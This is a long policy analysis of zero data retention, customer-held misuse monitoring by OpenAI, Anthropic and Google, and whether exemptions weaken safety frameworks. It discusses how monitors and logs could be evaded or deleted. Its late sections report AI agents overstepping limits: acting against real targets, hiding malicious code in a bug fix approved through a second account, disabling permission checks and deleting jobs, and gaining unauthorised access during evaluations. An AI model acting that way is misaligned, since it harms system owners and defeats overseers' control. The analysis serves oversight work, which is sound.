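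- **PSP:** OpenAI planned to begin the rollout in September, and by November its API documentation covered both forms. It has not said how many customers use either. The Next Web notes that PSP does not extend to consumer ChatGPT plans.
- **EFS:** the public beta had begun in late November. Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* has a request form, which does not guarantee access.
- **Google's logging:** the rules were in force, but only for one version of Gemini 4 Argon.

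OpenAI also has a related product at an earlier stage, called Private Inference. On November 25, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a trial with a small group of customers. 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes it as an alpha version with no published price. Private Inference and ZDR with PSP make up a package called Private Intelligence. PSP restricts what OpenAI's staff can see when its software checks for misuse, while Private Inference protects the text as the model answers.

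### How software can read text that staff cannot

Encryption alone does not prevent a provider from reading a customer's prompts. Software has to decrypt a prompt to analyse it, and at that point the text is readable in the computer's memory.

OpenAI's *EKM technical FAQ* describes how customer-managed keys work for application state, such as saved conversations. OpenAI creates a data key to encrypt the content, then encrypts that key with a second key that never leaves the customer's key service. To read anything, OpenAI's software must have the key service decrypt the data key. The customer can withdraw permission at any time, which makes all the stored text unreadable at once. Until then, OpenAI's software can read the text, and the customer has to trust OpenAI not to let an employee read it the same way.

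Confidential computing can close that gap. Special processors encrypt a program's memory while it runs and isolate it from the rest of the machine, so that even the company operating the server cannot read it. Remote attestation lets a customer check this. The chip measures the software that has started, signs the measurement with a key traceable to the manufacturer, and sends it to the customer, whose software compares it with the expected value.

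A small company that sells a private journal app describes in *confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026) how the app asks the company's server for evidence before sending any text. The app verifies AMD's signature on a report from the main processor, a fresh signed statement of what the machine loaded when it started, and evidence from the graphics chip that traces back to NVIDIA. It also rejects firmware below a minimum version. If any check fails, the app sends nothing. The expected values are part of the app's open-source code, so the company cannot quietly change them for one user.

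A provider could apply this to misuse detection by having the customer's key service release keys only to a detector that passes attestation. The detector could then read the text without giving staff access to it. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI uses confidential computing for Private Inference, in what it calls "attested confidential environments". OpenAI's August announcement of PSP doesn't mention the technique. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads the OpenAI team that works on this infrastructure, argues that confidential computing and attestation can support strong safety checks without routine human access. PSP may therefore use them already or adopt them later.

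Attestation proves which program is running, but not that the program is harmless. A customer would have to inspect the detector to know what it reports, but OpenAI has good reason not to publish it, because attackers could study it. The detector also has to change whenever somebody finds a new jailbreak. Each change produces a new measurement, which customers would have to approve or take on trust. Tetali lists software updates among the open problems, along with appeals, incidents and where to draw the boundaries of trust.

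One way around this would be to keep the detector secret but publish a small program around it that controls what gets out. If that program enforces a limit of one category and one severity per alert, customers don't need to know how the detector works. With 20 categories and four levels of severity, for instance, there are 80 possible alerts, so each can carry a little over six bits of information. Even a detector designed to smuggle out text would need about 1,000 alerts to transmit 130 words.

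Anthropic published an earlier method of private analysis, called Clio, in December 2024. A language model summarised each conversation, left out personal details and grouped similar conversations, and staff saw descriptions of groups above a minimum size. Clio suited questions about what many people do with Claude, but it was less suited to catching a single careful attacker, who might never belong to a group large enough to appear. It also required Anthropic to store conversations, and its privacy depended on the summaries and on internal access rules, which a customer cannot verify.

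### Four cases

#### An outsider with a stolen key

If an engineering firm holds its own records and its key is stolen, it has a copy of the thief's prompts, which it might lack under ordinary ZDR. The firm can separate the thief's requests from its engineers' requests, find out whom the thief was attacking and warn those targets. This is the clearest improvement over ZDR, and Anthropic lists stolen credentials among the things EFS looks for.

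The thief's API key would not normally open the firm's storage account, so the records should survive. A thief with an administrator's login could delete them.

If only the customer receives the flag, the response may be slow. An alert sent on a Friday night may not be handled until Monday, though that is still much better than the three weeks for which criminals linked to ShinyHunters used one victim's key. OpenAI also receives a signal, so it could step in over the weekend, but the signal's category and severity do not identify the stolen key. Unless OpenAI can match the signal to its own records of the request, it may have to suspend the whole firm or wait.

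The activist who rotated among several companies' keys would be harder to catch. Anthropic wants to correlate data "across time and accounts", and OpenAI mentions attackers who coordinate across accounts, but neither explains how its software would link requests held in different customers' storage. If the detector looks at each customer separately, an attacker can stay below every threshold, as in the earlier example where three cloud companies each had a third of the evidence. To link the requests, the provider needs information it can carry from one customer to another, such as network addresses or coded fragments of text, and some customers will object to that as well.

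#### A dishonest employee

If a developer at a bank uses the bank's coding assistant in the evenings to write malware, the alert should go to the bank. The bank knows whose login sent the prompts, can check whether the developer was working on an authorised security test, and can revoke the login the same day. A reviewer at Anthropic would see only that the account belongs to a bank.

This depends on who inside the bank reads the alerts. If the developer works on the team that administers the storage, he could learn of the investigation before it starts or delete the evidence. The bank would need to send alerts to people outside that team and make sure no single administrator can erase the log.

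The bank's interests may also differ from those of the developer's targets. It might dismiss the developer and tell nobody, to avoid publicity. Anthropic's announcement mentions no duty to report confirmed misuse. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic could notify the affected organisations because it had the text. Under EFS, the bank would decide whether to notify the targets.

Employees who do nothing wrong also lose some privacy. Under ZDR, an employer that kept no log of its own had no record of what staff typed into the model. It now has to store one, and in parts of Europe it may have to consult employee representatives first.

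#### A customer that is itself the abuser

The platform that gave life-science researchers access to Claude from unsupported countries used a ZDR service to hide what they were doing. If such a platform qualified for customer-held monitoring, it would keep the records and receive the alerts about its own conduct.

Under PSP, OpenAI would at least receive the category and severity of each alert. That may be enough to suspend a customer after repeated severe alerts about biology, but not to tell a weapons project from vaccine research. OpenAI can also move the customer to Safety Retention, which lets its staff read flagged content from then on. PSP could give OpenAI the grounds for suspicion it needs to make that change, even when each request looks harmless.

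EFS offers no protection here if flags go only to the customer. Anthropic would then have to rely on its real-time classifiers and its vetting of the customer. If Anthropic also gets a copy of each flag, it is in roughly the same position as OpenAI. Who receives the flags is therefore the most important detail missing from Anthropic's description.

An abusive customer can also use alerts to learn what to avoid. If it sees a full alert each time the detector finds a pattern, it can change its approach until the alerts stop. The provider could delay the alerts or make them vaguer, but then the engineering firm would take longer to find its thief.

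#### A false alarm

A customer that tests its clients' security will frequently set off alerts. Its staff can clear most of these faster than a provider could, because they can look up the contract that authorised the test.

The provider has a harder task, because it has to decide whether to believe its customers. In the earlier worked example with specialist customers, only about 2.4% of the accounts with six or more flags were malicious. Suppose OpenAI asks all of these accounts for an explanation, and each answers that its work was authorised. Because honest customers and abusers give the same answer, OpenAI still can't tell them apart.

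OpenAI learns something only when a customer shows it evidence, such as the prompts or the testing contract. Customers can share records when they appeal. But a law firm that adopted PSP because it may not show privileged documents to outsiders can't use those documents to get its account back. Such customers could agree in advance on an independent reviewer, perhaps an outside lawyer, who would read the prompts and give OpenAI only a verdict. OpenAI's announcement does not offer this.

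The customer's answer is much more useful in the stolen-key case. The customer has no motive to protect the thief, so if it says the requests were not its own, the provider can believe it.

### Whether a customer can delete or withhold the records

A customer that controls its own storage can ordinarily delete the records in it, whether accidentally in a routine clean-up or on purpose. It could also withdraw the encryption key, which has the same effect in seconds. The control that protects the insurer from theft and court orders would therefore also let an abuser destroy the evidence.

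Providers can limit this in several ways:

- **Write the record themselves.** If the provider's server puts each prompt into the customer's storage while answering it, the customer cannot leave any out. If the customer's own software did the writing, the provider would have to trust it.
- **Lock the storage.** Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell storage in which nobody can alter or delete a file before a set date.
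- **Keep a fingerprint of each record.** This is a short code computed from the text, which changes if anyone alters a word. A detector that later finds a record missing or changed would know it, although it could not restore the text.
- **Stop answering.** The provider could refuse requests whenever the storage or the key is unavailable.

A customer that needs uninterrupted service would dislike the last of these, because a fault in its storage would also shut down its AI model. But without it, an attacker could switch off the monitoring and keep using the model.

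OpenAI's technical requirements for customer storage may include some of these measures, but neither its August announcement nor its API documentation describes protection against deletion. Anthropic's announcement of EFS doesn't either. Google's logs are probably the hardest to tamper with, since Google writes them and holds the keys, but this arrangement also gives the customer less control.

### Is it still zero data retention?

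ZDR with PSP still meets OpenAI's definition of ZDR if OpenAI discards what its software reads. But OpenAI now requires the customer to keep text that used to disappear. A thief could steal that text, and an opponent in a lawsuit could demand it. An insurer that chose ZDR so that no log would exist anywhere no longer gets that protection.

When the customer holds the records, it keeps the benefits that many other businesses wanted. A software company that promised its clients that no AI provider would store their files can still keep that promise. OpenAI would have little to preserve under a court order like the one in the New York Times case. Anyone who wants the records has to ask the customer, who can object.

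Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, made a similar point about investigations in August. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) reports him as saying that no system can detect behaviour over time without retaining some information, and that ZDR moves the burden of investigating to the customer without removing it. He also contrasted OpenAI, which wanted customers to hold the case while it held the alert, with Anthropic, which wanted enough content to investigate by itself. On September 1, Anthropic announced EFS and moved most of the way to OpenAI's position.

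The name "zero data retention" (ZDR) fits the other designs less well. Google Cloud states that its logs "adhere to ZDR standards" for customers with a Cloud Master Agreement, yet Google makes the logs, encrypts them and analyses them for up to 30 days. The logs do meet a narrower standard: the text stays in the customer's environment and no Google employee reads it. OpenAI is more candid in using the term Private Retention. Anthropic says that EFS has "the privacy of" ZDR. That description is fair for a bank that worries only about who reads its files, but less fair for one that does not want the files to exist.

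"No human review" also guarantees less privacy than it did in 2023. Software then mostly scored single requests, and serious judgements needed a person. A language model can now process a month of a company's work and assess what the company is doing. A client whose merger plans go through such a system may not be much comforted that no person read them, though a system that outputs only a category and a severity can't reveal the plans.

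### What outsiders can check

The announcements and documentation for PSP, EFS and Google's logging give no figures for what share of attacks the software finds, how often it raises a false alarm or how long it takes. They also do not compare customer-held records with ordinary 30-day retention. By contrast, Anthropic has published test results for its classifiers that check single requests.

A customer can check some of the privacy claims itself. If the customer keeps the log in its own cloud account, it can see when the provider's software opened a file and how much the software read. If the customer also holds the encryption keys, it can see each request to unlock the data. These records don't show what happened to the text after the software read it, so the customer must rely on OpenAI's word that the copy is gone, unless OpenAI proves it with attestation. Gogia considers the architecture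 entirely feasible and verification the hard part.

Attestation would not show whether the detector catches anyone, which matters most for safety. Testing that requires simulated attacks by outsiders, who could delete part of the log halfway through an attack and check which alerts arrive, and where. They would also need to run ordinary work by security testers and biologists through the same system, because a detector that flags everybody would catch every simulated attack.

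OpenAI already has evaluators who could do this. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. A test of PSP would fall within that scope. For EFS, the cheapest start would be with the cooperating banks, which already pay people to attack their own systems and could report how many of those attacks Anthropic's software detected.

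## Whether safety frameworks hold for exempted customers

Developers' safety frameworks rarely address customers whose traffic nobody stores, and Anthropic has changed its position on monitoring several times.

### How Anthropic's policy treats monitoring

Since 2023, Anthropic's framework has been the Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. The policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026) includes an October 2024 plan for four layers of defence: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower classifiers that analyse answers afterwards, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks. The slower classifiers can be more thorough because no user is waiting for them.

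Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argued that the company met its ASL-3 standard, which required safeguards to withstand persistent attempts to misuse a model for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In May 2025, the standard had requirements in seven areas, including monitoring and the use of models in other companies' environments.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that it had "de-emphasized" the slower checks because it hadn't found them "actionable enough to prioritize". It also issued a new version of its policy that month.

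The latest revision, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on July 8. For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, it recommends limits on the model's behaviour "and/or measures for quickly detecting and acting on Usage Policy violations". The "and/or" means a developer could rely on the limits without monitoring. Either way, the developer also needs a strong case that attackers can't reliably get around its measures. Anthropic's own plan for such models lists classifiers, access controls, outside testing and threat intelligence, but no stored record of customers' traffic.

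By the time its models can automate AI research, Anthropic plans to keep logs of all its critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and misconduct. Anthropic calls this goal "eyes on everything", and its policy sets no similar goal for customers' traffic.

In April 2026, Anthropic completed an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards, and in June it made retention mandatory for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. About four months earlier, in February, it had given monitoring of stored traffic a low priority. That passage concerned biological and chemical weapons, while the June rule was largely about hacking, which makes the reversal less abrupt.

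### Retention in the August 2026 risk report

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months that describes its safeguards and estimates the remaining risk. In the August report, Anthropic defended mandatory retention, though it expected customers to dislike the policy.

According to a security blogger's analysis, rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave a second reason for the rule besides misuse spread across many requests. Thieves may use a customer's account to attack that customer, its employees or its clients. Anthropic said it had seen such attacks and had caught several only by looking across many requests. This is the best published evidence that stored traffic reveals attacks that other checks miss, although "several" is vague and a count of flags might also have exposed them.

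The report rates four risks: misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research, known chemical and biological weapons, and novel ones. It doesn't rate hacking separately, even though hacking is the main reason for retention. Anthropic covers hacking in its Frontier Compliance Framework from December 2025. The risk report therefore gives a conclusion for biological weapons, where Anthropic had relied little on stored traffic, but none for hacking, where it considers stored traffic essential.

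### Other frameworks and the law

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework treated user monitoring as one possible safeguard among several. Microsoft's 2025 framework listed abuse monitoring among its measures, and Amazon promised not to release models above its danger thresholds without appropriate safeguards. Under wording like this, a developer can exempt some customers from monitoring without breaking its framework, as long as it judges the remaining safeguards sufficient.

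In August 2026, OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

Company safety frameworks became a foundation for regulations such as California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and forbids materially false or misleading statements about how they follow it. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

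Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The code asks signatories to keep gathering evidence about a model's risks after release. Signatories must also report serious incidents within two to fifteen days of learning about them, depending on the harm.

Neither text requires a 30-day log of customers' prompts. In both, the reporting deadline starts when the developer learns of the incident, so an exemption that delays or prevents discovery also delays or prevents the report.

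### A five-step argument

The case against exemptions can be put in five premises:

1. A framework allows release only if safeguards bring the risk low enough.
2. The evidence that they do so counts monitoring.
3. Exempted traffic lacks part of that monitoring.
4. Serious misuse could come through exempted traffic.
5. Nothing else makes up for the loss.

If all five are true, the developer's safety conclusion does not apply to exempted traffic. That traffic could still be safe, but the developer would not have shown that it is.

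#### Release depends on adequate safeguards

The first premise is no longer strictly true of Anthropic. Early versions of its policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following the recommendations on its own. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic could therefore acknowledge that exempted traffic carries more risk and still sell to exempted customers if it judged that the benefits were greater.

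But the policy still requires Anthropic to estimate the risk left after its safeguards and to explain whether the benefits justify that risk. If Anthropic calls a risk "low" because of safeguards that some customers don't have, the estimate is incomplete, whether or not the release decision depends on it. The argument would still work if its first premise were weakened to say that a developer justifies release by claiming that its safeguards keep the risk low.

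Outsiders may doubt that a company would follow even clear rules. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, takes such documents "seriously" but not "literally". He expects that if a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, its developer will change the threshold. For exempted customers, the published reasoning is therefore more useful than the formal rule, because outsiders can at least check whether the reasoning applies to those customers.

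#### The evidence counts monitoring

For biological weapons, the second premise is weak. Anthropic's February case relied mainly on real-time classifiers, and it assumed that an amateur would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Getting them would require a jailbreak that worked on most questions without making the answers much worse, and Anthropic knew of none in public circulation. None of this depends on storing a customer's prompts, so a hospital with ZDR gets the same protection as one without it.

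Monitoring mattered more for users whom Anthropic had exempted from the classifiers. One life sciences company could have up to 10,000 of these exemptions, and a few hundred other users also had them, not counting US government users with security clearances. Anthropic considered the theft of a key from one of these organisations "unlikely, though not implausible", partly because it monitored how trusted customers used the model.

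A customer with both a classifier exemption and zero data retention would create a serious gap, because software would not block its dangerous biology requests and nobody could reread them later. A rule that no user may have both would close the gap. Since November 2025, Anthropic has given classifier exemptions at large organisations to individual employees instead of the whole organisation, which leaves fewer exempted keys to steal.

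For hacking, the second premise is strong, because Anthropic credits comparison across requests with catching real attacks.

#### Exempted traffic lacks part of the monitoring

Some monitoring still applies to exempt customers. Under the temporary zero data retention arrangement for Fable, Anthropic states that its real-time classifiers and "enforcement systems continue to apply to all traffic", so it can still count how often an account is flagged and close the account.

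Ordinary monitoring may also cover only a small share of traffic. Anthropic's August report gives sampling rates for the software that monitors its own staff's use of AI. One monitor examines 25% of the potentially impactful actions by common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal API traffic that involves tools, and about 0.02% of everything else. These figures don't apply to customers, and Anthropic may well check customers' stored traffic more thoroughly. But they show that a company can log its traffic and have software examine very little of it. If a provider normally examined 0.2% of a customer's requests, an exemption would remove less detection than customers or regulators might expect.

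Investigators can search a log later even if no one read it at the time, so exempted traffic loses some protection. But no one can estimate how much until the developer publishes what share of its customers' traffic it actually monitors.

#### Serious misuse could come through exempted traffic

Customer vetting is the best objection to the fourth premise, but it doesn't stop someone from getting hold of a trusted party's access.

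In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a software flaw to get an API key, according to rud.is. The key gave access to several models, including Mythos Preview. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but Mythos Preview had been accessible for about two weeks by then. The contractors did not reach customers' data.

It might seem that a provider can ignore the problem if exempt customers send only a little of its traffic. But the important figure is the share of attackers who use exempt accounts. Suppose monitoring of stored traffic catches 80% of the attack campaigns that real-time classifiers miss, and catches none on exempt accounts:

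| Missed campaigns that run through exempt accounts | Share that nobody catches |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| 5% | 24% |
| 50% | 60% |

These numbers are invented, but an exemption that does little harm while attackers are unaware of it could do far more once they look for it. Some software makers advertise that their products run under ZDR, which would help an attacker decide whose keys to steal.

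#### Nothing else makes up for the loss

Developers can offer exempt customers a restricted version of a model, as Anthropic does by allowing temporary ZDR on Fable but not on Mythos. This is sensible because stored records matter most for the version that refuses less.

Restricting the model can't fully replace keeping records of its use, partly because classifiers have to recognise a dangerous request when it arrives. In a post on Fable 5's biology safeguards, Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look "like ordinary research pursuits". Anthropic has also published a list of the hacking harms that Fable 5's classifiers are and are not designed to prevent. Even when the classifiers work perfectly, they don't block the harms in the second group.

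Classifiers can also fail without anyone noticing. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biology did not run on traffic from the outside workers who rate its models' answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access without these classifiers. The setting that switched off the classifiers also stopped the system from recording flags, so there was no unusual flag count to notice.

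Anthropic still had the conversations, so it ran a newer model over them. The model flagged 62 transcripts that weren't part of authorised testing, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. Anthropic was also reassured by its view that building a weapon takes sustained help over weeks. But the 50,000 people had 133 million exchanges, an average of about 2,700 each, which is enough for many of these workers to have had sustained help. The stored transcripts are much better evidence that nothing went badly wrong than Anthropic's view about how weapons are built.

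If the same fault had affected a customer with ZDR, Anthropic would have had neither flags nor text, so it could have fixed the classifiers but not found out what they had missed. The episode also led Anthropic to change its February rating for this category of weapons from "very low" to "low", so even with the transcripts it became less confident in its earlier conclusion.

Better testing could partly make up for this. Anthropic regularly sends identical test prompts through its own platform, Amazon's cloud and Google's to check that all three block the same content. These tests don't need any customer's text, but they are only reliable if the test account has the same settings as the customer's. Presumably no such test used the contractors' setting, or it would have found the fault. A provider could run the tests every day on an account for each type of exemption, so that a failure would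 go undetected for hours instead of months.

### Applying the argument to three models

| What the customer uses | Biological weapons | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 with ZDR | Safety case carries over | No catastrophic-risk case depends on storage, but ordinary cybercrime is possible |
| Claude Fable 5.2 with temporary ZDR | Mostly carries over | Does not carry over |
| Claude Fable 5.2 with customer-held monitoring | Carries over, with some ability to check failures | Depends on who gets the alerts and how well the detector works |

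#### A model below the threshold

In February, Anthropic listed Haiku 4.5 among the models whose abilities were too limited to add much catastrophic risk "even if fully accessible" to attackers. Its argument for these models doesn't rely on monitoring, so its conclusion also applies to customers with zero data retention.

Developers can have several thresholds, though. Claude Opus 4.6 is not a Covered Model, so customers can use it with ZDR. But it has ASL-3 protections because Anthropic couldn't rule out that it would give dangerous help with biological weapons. The availability of ZDR therefore doesn't mean that a model is too weak to be dangerous. The safety case for Opus 4.6 depends on the classifiers.

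A safety framework's threshold also concerns catastrophes, and many crimes are less severe than that. The misuse cases that Anthropic (2026) published in September involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and included the data thieves and missile developers described earlier. It reported no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos, which suggests that their safeguards were working, though attackers had also had much less time with them. Anthropic sells models from the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus families with ZDR, so a framework can hold for exempted customers and still leave the public exposed to serious harm.

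#### A capable model with real-time blocking only

The argument succeeds most clearly for Fable 5.2 under temporary ZDR. For biology, the classifiers provide most of the protection, and the customer's exemption mainly removes the ability to check afterwards if they fail. For hacking, Anthropic granted the second and third premises when it called stored traffic essential, and stolen keys support the fourth. Restricting the offer to vetted customers' internal use reduces the danger but doesn't replace the missing comparison between requests.

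Anthropic did not necessarily break its own policy. The policy lets it depart from a safeguard it has described, as long as it tracks and reports noteworthy changes. Anthropic should also make "a strong attempt" to ensure that ongoing changes do not significantly increase risk, but this provision expressly excludes temporary changes. A few months of ZDR during a move to a better arrangement fits that exclusion. If Anthropic kept extending ZDR, it would become hard to call temporary, and Anthropic would need to show that the extra risk was small.

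#### A capable model with customer-held monitoring

Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards and OpenAI's Private Safety Processing both let software compare requests again, so the third premise is at least partly false. If a classifier failed for months, the provider could ask to run a newer one over whatever records the customer still had. A 30-day window would cover only the end of an eleven-month fault, as would an ordinary 30-day log.

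The safety conclusion holds best for customers with good reason to act on an alert, and poorly for an abusive customer who is the only one to receive the alerts. Until someone publishes test results for the detectors, a careful framework should treat customer-held monitoring as a promising replacement for stored logs, but not an equal one.

### Harmful actions by an AI agent

Vetting customers does not protect against an AI agent that exceeds an honest user's instructions, and recent tests suggest that the strongest models pose this risk. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times on several models with internet access and reduced safeguards. According to rud.is, an agent acted against real targets online in ten of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious attempt, an agent hid malicious code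 inside a genuine bug fix for an open-source project, then used a second account to approve its own change. Customers get these models with more safeguards, so such behaviour should be rarer in ordinary use.

#### What Anthropic's own incidents show about records

Anthropic has had agents misbehave both with and without a stored record. In one case, an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive group of computers. Old instructions caused it to start more agents with permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic noticed because the jobs disappeared. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it can't confirm this because it has no record.

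A customer with ZDR that kept no log of its own would be in the same position. The customer would see the damage and could stop the agent, but neither it nor the provider could tell whether the agent had misunderstood its task or ignored an instruction. The difference matters for safety because a misunderstanding might call for clearer prompts, while a model that knowingly ignores instructions might need retraining.

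In three other cases, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations, and Anthropic had the transcripts but didn't look at them for months. The earliest incident happened in April 2026 and went undetected for roughly three months, according to a letter from US Representative Casar's office. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

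According to rud.is, the hacking incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating all occurred in traffic that its software sampled at 0.2%. If the software picks each request independently at that rate, it has about an 18% chance of reading at least one of an agent's 100 requests. Retention let Anthropic reconstruct events once it had a reason to look, but with so little traffic sampled, it didn't lead to quick detection. The company has since extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents built on its strongest models, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

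#### Which safeguards still work

Real-time classifiers help when an agent's action looks dangerous in itself, such as writing code to attack a server. They are less useful when an action is wrong only because nobody authorised it. For example, deleting a folder is routine, but whether it is acceptable depends on what the user asked for.

A different real-time check could catch some of these actions under ZDR. Software could compare the agent's latest step with the user's instructions before the step goes ahead, since both are often in the same request. This works less well when one agent hands a small task to another, because the second agent's request may not include the original instructions.

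Customer-held records work better for this problem than for deliberate misuse. The bank knows what it authorised, has reason to find out what went wrong, and gains nothing by helping the agent hide it. But the new systems may not look for such behaviour. OpenAI says its system should reveal, for example, an agent that continues after someone tells it to stop. Anthropic cites "autonomous misbehavior" as a reason for its system, but the signals it lists are attempts at hacking or biological work and signs of stolen credentials.

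#### What the developer fails to learn

Exemptions also limit what the developer can learn about its model. Banks, hospitals and law firms are among the customers most likely to want ZDR, and they give agents access to some of the most sensitive systems. If a fault appears mainly in those settings, the developer may never see an example of it.

Suppose an agent makes an unauthorised payment once in every 100,000 sessions, and only when connected to a bank's payment system. A million such sessions would produce about ten cases. If 95% of them run under ZDR, the developer has records of only 50,000 sessions, and there is a 61% chance that none of those records contains a case. If so, the developer could honestly report that it had never seen the behaviour in customers' traffic, even though several banks had each seen it once and assumed they had set something up wrongly.

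Anthropic's policy doesn't address this directly. In the section on misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, Anthropic expects the danger to arise first inside AI companies, and perhaps later in governments and elsewhere. A modest remedy would be to make incident reports a condition of the exemption. The bank would keep its own record of what its agents did and, after a serious failure, send the developer a description with the confidential details removed. The developer could then connect similar failures at different banks without holding any bank's text.

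### What a framework would have to disclose

A few facts would let outsiders judge whether a framework's conclusion covers exempted customers:

- For each risk, whether the developer's conclusion depends on stored traffic. Anthropic came close to this in February, when it said that it had de-emphasised its slower checks for biological weapons.
- How much of each model's traffic nobody stores, with separate figures for agents and for each cloud company that hosts the model.
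- How much of the stored traffic software actually reads. Anthropic now gives such figures for its staff's use of AI but not for customers.
- Whether any user has both ZDR and an exemption from the real-time classifiers.
- How the developer discovered each serious case of misuse, how long that took, and whether the account was exempt.
- What the developer does when it finds that a classifier failed on traffic it can no longer read.

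The enforcement totals that companies currently publish don't show whether safety frameworks hold for exempted customers. Anthropic reported banning 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, which shows that it enforces its rules on a large scale. But the total doesn't distinguish spam accounts from a stolen key at an exempt company, and one such key could matter more than a million spam accounts.

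Developers have a fair reason to keep some details private, since a list of the signals a detector looks for, or the names of customers without stored logs, would help attackers. They could publish overall percentages without this risk. For the more sensitive facts, a developer could show the full evidence to outside reviewers and publish the reviewers' verdict.

Anthropic's policy already requires such a review when a report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewers see almost everything and publish their view of the reasoning and the redactions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also ask for a review, but thezvi notes that it did not ask for one for the August report.

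In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed that the law should require developers of the most capable models to show how they have reduced catastrophic risks, publish their findings and answer to a government agency. Hacking was one of the four risks it named. A regulator with that power could ask for the figures on exempted traffic without waiting for companies to volunteer them.

Anthropic's next risk report will be an early test of voluntary disclosure. The August report covered the situation as of July 15, when data retention was mandatory for all Fable users. The next one is due by mid-February 2027, and the policy requires it to describe noteworthy departures, even temporary ones, from the safeguards in the August report. Zero data retention on Fable, which began on September 1, is such a departure. To be useful, the report would need to include the number of customers who used it, their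 share of Fable's traffic, and whether Anthropic still considers the risk from hacking acceptable for them.
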